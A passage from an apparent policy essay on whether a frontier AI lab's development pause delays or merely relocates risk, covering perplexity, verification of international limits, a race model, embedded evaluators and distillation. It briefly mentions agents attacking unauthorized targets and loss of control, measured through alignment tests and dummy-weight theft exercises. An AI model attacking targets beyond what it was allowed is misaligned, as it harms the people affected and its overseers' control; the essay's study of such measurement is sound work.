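where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A follower whose skill came mostly from practice, as GLM-5.3's did, could pass a dangerous level without much change in the measure.

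International limits would be even harder to check. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

The same article describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it has fewer chips. This supports telling China about incidents. Amodei's first essay discusses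 sharing this information much less than it discusses chips. The two governments have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents.

Embedded evaluators could at least make it possible to check American promises, but Mowshowitz finds that companies are giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that the whole scheme may protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That payment gives critics a reason to doubt the findings, even if the evaluators are honest.

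### Telling delay from relocation

If a pause delayed risk, the best model held by any developer would reach a given level of capability later. At the frontier's recent pace, a six-week delay amounts to 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Release dates are also a poor guide because companies use models internally for months before releasing them. Evaluators inside each company could record when its models cross a capability threshold. Those records would show whether a pause delayed every developer or only the one that paused.

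If a pause has moved risk to another developer, that developer should cross the threshold first, at about the time the leader would have or soon afterwards, and with weaker safeguards. A follower's release during a pause isn't enough to show this. Z.ai, for example, would probably have published GLM-5.3's weights in August even without a pause. Stronger evidence would be that a rival sped up its plans or hired the leader's researchers because the leader had stopped.

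Showing that risk has fallen requires different measurements. Anthropic could run the same alignment tests before and after its delay, and let outsiders try to steal dummy weights from its servers each time. If agents attack unauthorized targets less often after the delay, or the outsiders can no longer steal the weights, the delay was useful. The benefit would reach further if other developers adopted the improvements before crossing the same threshold.

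The value of s may be the most useful number to measure. If slowing the leader slows its followers, Chinese models should improve more slowly on private tests after the supply of new American models shrinks. Developers that collected the most from Claude, such as MiniMax, should slow more than DeepSeek, which appears to have collected much less. However, stronger defenses against distillation and new limits on rented chips arrived within weeks of Anthropic's delay, so any of the three could cause a Chinese slowdown in early 2027.
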